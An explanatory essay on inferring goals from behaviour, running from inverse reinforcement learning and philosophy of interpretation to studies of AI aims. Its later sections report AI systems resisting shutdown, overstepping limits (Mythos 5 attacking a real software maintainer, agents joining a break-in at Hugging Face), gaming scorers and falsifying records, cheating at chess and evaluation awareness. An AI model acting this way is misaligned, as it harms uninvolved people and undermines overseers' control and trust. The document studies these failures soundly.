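where $\gamma$, the discount rate, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Suppose a woman walks home from her office through a park, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One observer thinks she gets 10 for arriving home and nothing for reaching the park, so the walk is worth 9 when she sets out. Another thinks she gets 4.5 for reaching the park and 5 for going on home, which is also worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. This second observer must add that she loses 5 if she turns back from the park and 0.5 if she lingers there, or she would have a reason to go back and forth collecting rewards.

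Both observers will predict the same walk, but they disagree about whether she values reaching the park in itself or only as a way of getting home. So even when we know the planner, we can be unsure which goals are final and which are instrumental. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, the only remaining uncertainty is a potential of this kind.

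The other kind of change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose an angler has an even chance of catching a fish. She might get a reward of 2 for a catch and 0 otherwise, or she might get 1 for an afternoon by the lake whether she catches anything or not. Fishing is worth 1 on average in both cases, so if reading at home is worth 1.2, she will tend to stay in and read either way.

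Now someone restocks the lake, and her chance of a catch rises to 90 per cent. Fishing is now worth 1.8 if she wants fish, but still 1 if she likes the lake. Observers who agreed completely about her behaviour will now make opposite predictions. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when rewards can depend on results, so a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects.

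Watching her at several lakes would help if the observer knew her planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that, with a known planner and actions whose effects differ sufficiently across environments, the observer can learn a reward function that carries over to new environments, even without identifying it completely. If the planner is unknown, each new lake only reveals more of her policy, and every reward function can still be paired with some planner that fits all of it.

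### What happens when the assumed planner is wrong

Observers usually have to assume how an agent turns its goals into actions, and for people the assumption is never quite right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong it can be before the observer infers misleading rewards. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee against being misled if the agent departs from it at all. Under the Boltzmann model, which assumes that better actions are more probable, the observer can still identify the best policies as long as the agent's most probable action in every situation is the best one, whatever the pattern of its other mistakes.

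Systematic errors break that condition. If a chess player falls for the same trap in most of her games, the losing move is her most probable one, and the observer will conclude that she likes it. Watching more games will only make the observer more confident.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate either. Suppose a jay eats one acorn today, although waiting a month would get it two. If a month's delay reduces the value of food to the jay by more than half, eating now is the right choice even for a bird that wants as many acorns as possible. An observer who thinks the delay reduces it by only a tenth would expect the two later acorns to be worth 1.8 acorns today, and would conclude that the jay doesn't much want the extra one.

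The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers model people's travel, warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A commuter who always drives may dislike trains, or may not know that a station has opened nearby.

Skalse and Abate use a strict standard, which requires the inferred rewards to have exactly the same best policies as the true ones. A slightly wrong discount rate will presumably lead to slightly wrong conclusions, but Skalse and Abate left that question for later work.

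### Quine's rabbit and Davidson's charity

W. V. Quine described a similar problem in language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask more questions, but would have to translate those too, and could keep any of the three meanings by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

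Donald Davidson noticed that an interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time. If a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity: the interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpreters had to do this, because otherwise they would have no reason to attribute beliefs to the speaker.

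The principle of charity limits how much error an interpreter may attribute to other people, so that what they say and do becomes evidence of what they think and want. A known planner plays the same role in inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's claim that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

### Why people can read one another

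People understand each other fairly well even though, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, the planner problem applies to human observers too. Since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. When a chess player groans at her own blunder, spectators conclude that she wanted to win, because they would groan at a blunder if they wanted to win.

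People who interpret another person's behaviour in effect use their own planner as a model of hers. This works because people's brains are alike. That assumption fails for an alien, so a groan from a creature with a different kind of mind might mean anything or nothing.

Some readers of Armstrong's essay thought he had overstated the problem. One described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. An account in which the sandwich-maker always does the opposite of what they want would imply that they wanted to stab someone. The reader argued that this is absurd, so a few obvious tests like it will rule out most of the harmful accounts. Armstrong agreed that any particular account is easy to reject, but said that a great many remain. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to specifying the right answer by hand.

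The reader is right to dismiss the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want, but Armstrong's argument is stronger where people make systematic errors. A smoker who says she wants to give up and then lights a cigarette may want to smoke, or may be failing to do what she wants, and sensible people disagree about which. The sandwich test also relies on knowing that a stabbing hurts. Someone who watched an alien push a blade into its own body might be seeing it injure itself, eat or reproduce.

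An observer could instead assume that agents are reasonably competent. A comment in *reward learning summary* proposes testing each planner on randomly chosen reward functions and giving more weight to planners that do well on average, because planners that work are more likely to exist. This makes it less likely that a chess player ignores her rewards or always picks the move with the lowest reward. It does not rule out a perfectly competent agent that wants only to do exactly what it does, so the observer would also have to prefer simple goals.

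With both assumptions, the observer might decide that the woman who always loses wants to lose and is good at it. The observer could correct this by watching her other moves in a full game, since someone skilled at losing would give away her queen early. But assuming competence still risks mistaking inability for a strange desire. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested combining simple goals with effective planners, and added that this tends to find instrumental goals.

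### Experiments, origins and internals

Experiments can reveal more about what an agent wants than passive observation can, if the experimenter makes a modest assumption about how the agent plans. Suppose someone gives the losing chess player lessons, and she begins to win. The obvious conclusion is that she had wanted to win all along. This assumes that as people learn, their actions bring them closer to what they want, which is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality. Dickinson's test with rats and disliked food relied on something similar. A sceptic could still say that the chess player wants to lose and the lessons confused her.

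An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many good outcomes as possible. It has learned that treatment A works for 60 per cent of its patients and treatment B for 40 per cent. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Its choice for them depends on how well it believes each treatment works at that blood pressure.

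Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects treatments A and B, both of which fit everything that happened with the earlier patients. Under the first, A will work for 80 per cent of the new patients and B for 20 per cent, while under the second, A will work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which set it holds, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

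From the record, an observer can tell that the AI believes A is somewhere between 40 percentage points worse than B and 80 points better. Without any data, the difference could have been up to 100 points either way. In other cases an observer can rule out a choice completely, especially if the new condition was common among the earlier patients. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

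Knowing how an agent came about helps in a different way, by making some planners more likely. An observer who knows that an animal's brain evolved by natural selection can expect it to save energy and use rough rules that worked for the animal's ancestors. One could go further and treat every apparent error as the best choice in the ancestral environment, given limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes humans want what evolution selected for, and the taste for diet soda shows that they don't.

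A single action can leave open questions that inspecting the agent's internals can settle. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will win.

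In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, but both lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell them apart. She is after the money if the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and she bets when that chance is *above* one half, and she is after Bob if it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and she bets when it is *below* one half.

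This depends on knowing that a quantity in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning. In a program, accurate labels might show this, but brains have no labels. An observer would have to learn what the quantity responds to and what changes when somebody alters it. That is a lot of work, but it is an ordinary scientific problem. The observer would still be assuming that Alice wants whatever her decision procedure promotes. That seems much safer than assuming perfect rationality, though no observation could prove it.

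### What competence implies about an agent's knowledge

Competent behaviour can reveal a good deal about what an agent knows, as long as the observer already knows its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that take instructions. Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ smaller goals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine the probability $P$ that any given action in any given state leads to any given next state, with an error of at most

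$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot knows that a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The experimenter tells it to push the door ten times, but first to step left or right. The robot succeeds if it steps left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it steps right and the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 2, stepping right gives a 62 per cent chance of success, and when $k$ is 3, stepping left gives 65 per cent. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left as $k$ rises from 2 to 3, and the experimenter can infer from this that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

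If an event has an even chance of happening, a flawless agent that can handle 51 goals in sequence reveals that probability to within 0.1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires an agent that can handle 5,001. The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose at random. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method still worked well on average with agents that failed completely at some goals, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

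*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is less than one half. The limit is needed because an agent half as good as the best could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, but Cifuentes notes that such an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may not need to know how the world works underneath.

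Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and shows that its tasks determine which distinctions it has to make. Like the frog in a pond without pellets, an agent need not distinguish between situations if no task depends on the difference.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which says that an agent must have a model of what causes what if it keeps succeeding when the mechanisms around it change. A thermostat is not such an agent, because it controls the temperature only while everything around it works as before. This theorem, too, applies only if the observer knows the agent's utility, the quantity it is trying to increase.

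Richens and colleagues compare their method with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a model. Their method recovers the model from a policy and a goal, so it cannot help someone who doesn't know the goal. The recovered model describes how the environment really works, which may differ from what the agent believes. If one assumes instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs, but the experimenter still has to set the goals.

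The theorem does not cover natural selection, because nobody can give selection an instruction and observe what it chooses. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can pursue goals one step away perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Selection is similarly short-sighted. Eyes and wings may be as good as anything a planner with a model of the world could design, but these theorems give no reason to think that selection has such a model.

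## Inferring the aims of AI systems from what they do

Unlike natural selection, AI systems routinely take instructions from people. People can also run the same system a thousand times with one sentence of the prompt changed, read what it writes before it answers, and inspect the numbers inside it. Biologists seldom have this much access to an animal.

Most of these systems are large language models. These are neural networks that first learn to predict human writing and are then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Developers call such a model an agent once it can act, for instance by running commands on a computer, whether or not it has goals in any stricter sense. Some agents have done serious things that nobody asked for. The Decoder reported that after one case in July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, called for investigations into the "motives" behind the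 worst incidents.

### Behaviour

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". By 1978 some researchers expected that people would soon be talking with apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter, but when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. In one sequence of sixteen signs, Nim asked over and over for an orange.

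Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, is repeating these mistakes. A popular example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

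They also object that some experiments lack controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models may have done so simply because they were following instructions. In another, models played chess against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, even though these may just have been bad moves.

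Other results may sound alarming only because of the story around them. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if the model wavered between them, but Summerfield and colleagues think this prompt has the same structure as one telling a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down.

They don't claim that scheming is impossible, and say the risk is serious enough to deserve better evidence. Some later work has moved in the direction they wanted. One of the experiments they criticised was run by Anthropic. In it, a model blackmailed a fictional employee over an affair, in a scenario that left it few other ways to reach its goal. Anthropic has since published case studies that include variations on each scenario, where available, and rough estimates of how often the behaviour occurs.

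The complaint about contrived stories no longer applies to cheating at tasks, which has now been seen in real incidents, but it still applies to power-seeking. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power.

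Researchers can also turn behaviour into a score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how fully a model uses its abilities from how able it is, which measures such as maximum entropy goal-directedness do not do. Their score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

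where $R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_0$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_c$ is the best result that the model's abilities allow. Random behaviour scores 0. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly for lack of skill.

In one test, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by several per cent. To find out how well the model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size. If random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would allow 16.8, and its actual towers average 16.2, then it has gained 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice,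 a score of about 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

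A low score does not show that a model has a different goal. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, or it may have failed to work out how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The main limit on using these tests to discover a model's aims is that the experimenters supply the goal, so a model with a strong goal of its own would just score badly at stacking blocks.

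### Changing one fact

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown so that they could finish a set of maths problems. This looked like a wish to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) rebuilt the situation and varied what Gemini 2.5 Pro was told, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied at once |
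|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The model also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the 93 per cent failure rate in the first version includes harmless acts such as handing in answers early. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

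The last version is the most informative about motive. A system that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing the problems as before, while one that resisted only to finish them would no longer have a reason. The results suggest that staying switched on was an instrumental goal, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had misjudged which instruction mattered more.

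Clearer instructions can reduce shutdown resistance, but how much depends on their wording. Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It also found that clarity mattered, but Palisade's clarifications did not remove all resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than DeepMind's own.

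One reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that the result was not reassuring. A model that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task is reasoning just as safety researchers had predicted, the reader argued, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that wanting to finish this task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no additional evidence of such a tendency. Both points seem right. The experiment is evidence against survival being a strong final goal in this setting, but an instrumental goal can do as much damage while it lasts.

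Changing what a model knows can also show that a belief was not driving its behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise with a simulated target and a real internet connection. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The model had described its target as a made-up character. In August the institute was still unsure how far the model had believed that, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking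 during testing* (2026).

If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident offline. Partway through a long task, a model typically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

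After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The model may have considered the harm and given it too little weight, or the judgement it gave when questioned may have played no part in its decisions during the task. The replays do not show which is correct. Dickinson would have called similar behaviour in a rat a habit. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

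In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that someone was testing its conduct.

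A model may think it is being tested, which UK AISI calls evaluation awareness. This is a problem for any experiment that changes one fact, because the change may also affect whether the model thinks it is in a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89 per cent of the cases where it had received a warning and still did not comply.

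### Stated reasons

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may be an incomplete record of their motives. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. The hints often led models to change their answers, but reliance on the hint appeared in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

Reasons can be informative even when they are bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument about the maintainer that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the software came with a file of instructions for an AI assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. It gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones, so lack of ability does not explain them. All of these arguments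 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The investigators infer that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably to complete its task.

This inference does not require believing what the model said. But the one-sided pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real. Arguments for a true conclusion are more likely to be sound, so we would expect most of the bad arguments to support the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would add a case in which the target was simulated but the model could finish its task only by treating it as real. If the invalid arguments then supported the conclusion that the target was real, motivated reasoning would be the natural explanation.

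A model can also have good reason to believe it is in a simulation. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which the instructions told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a set-up error had connected them to the internet. An investigator who ignored those instructions could easily mistake the models' reasonable belief for indifference to harm.

Stated reasons were most useful in the Hugging Face case. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI at first said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. METR's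 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test calculated their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained those answers, so they needed to know how the scoring worked more than they needed the solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. Someone who knew this and saw only the agents' actions would have wondered why they kept going when they could already pass, and might have guessed that they wanted something other than a good score. The agents' reasoning showed that they kept going because they falsely believed the check existed.

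Even so, a wish to pass its own test does not fully explain what each agent did. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances but could produce useful information for the others. METR found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help "peers". Some of the agents that ran these experiments already thought they could not pass, so they had little to lose. One researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken one another's requests as instructions. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so it could not choose between these explanations.

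The investigators could not run new experiments on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. There was too much text for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. METR warns that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it read about. There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed that the scoring program would not read it.

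### Internals

Researchers can sometimes find a goal inside a network and change it. Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, so its behaviour fitted two goals.

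The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. They could often send the network to a place without cheese by altering these numbers. An observer would need something similar to understand Alice's poker bet.

The aims of language models are much harder to infer, but researchers have had some success with short-term ones. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Before it began the second line, an internal pattern associated with the word "rabbit" was already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So the model had picked the rhyme in advance and written towards it.

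An aim that lasts beyond one line is harder to find. Also in 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. Because the training data helped, the exercise does not show that internals alone would have been enough. The researchers had also planted a definite objective, and an ordinary model may have none as definite.

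A model can represent a concept without having it as a goal. For example, a model that summarises a murder story has to represent murder. To show that a concept works as a goal, researchers would have to alter it inside the model and see the model's behaviour change direction in many different situations. Even then, some ambiguity between planners and rewards would remain. The two 2026 investigations of motive and the shutdown study all relied on what models did and said, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which specialises in model internals, carried out the shutdown study.

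### Whether human text justifies human readings

People who attribute human motives to natural selection have no reason to expect the description to fit, because nothing human went into the process. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is at least a possible cause of human-like motives.

Summerfield and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the strategies for deception and gaining power that people constantly write about, as models do with other kinds of planning. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to stop other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, which they could have learned from human data. That might also help explain why the Hugging Face agents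 helped one another, though training in collaboration would explain it too.

Interpreting a model as if it were a person also sometimes predicts its behaviour correctly. Everitt and colleagues told a model to "really go for it" in some runs and told it that its answer didn't matter in others. As one would expect with people, the encouragement improved its results and the discouragement made them worse, although the encouraged model still performed well below its capability.

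But training on human text also makes human-sounding words weaker evidence. Spectators could interpret the chess player's groan because their brains were like hers. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of groans can produce one in the right place whatever is going on inside it. One of the agents in the Hugging Face case wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered that it could communicate with others. It would be likely to write this if it had something like human excitement, but also if it had only learned what people write at such moments.

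Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. This is a good reason not to assume that an aim displayed in one scenario will carry over to another. The comparison is less reassuring about what happens within a scenario, because an actor's violence is staged, whereas Mythos 5 had a real internet connection and directed its attack at a real person.

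The replays also show where interpreting a model as if it were human can go wrong. If a colleague says that a plan would harm a stranger, we usually expect them to hesitate at least a little before carrying it out. People do sometimes act against their own judgement, as many smokers do, but Mythos 5 went ahead in every run with the 16 additions. Someone who trusted its answers as they would a colleague's would have predicted its conduct badly. The model may have learned from human writing what people consider wrong, without that knowledge influencing its actions as much as it influences most people's.

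Training on human text is a good reason to expect a model to have familiar concepts and strategies, but a much weaker reason to expect its aims to be as strong as a human's or to stay the same across situations. Explaining a model's behaviour in human terms is useful mainly as a source of guesses to test. In the shutdown experiment, a wish to survive and a wish to finish the work were both natural human explanations, and the way to distinguish them was to let the model finish first.
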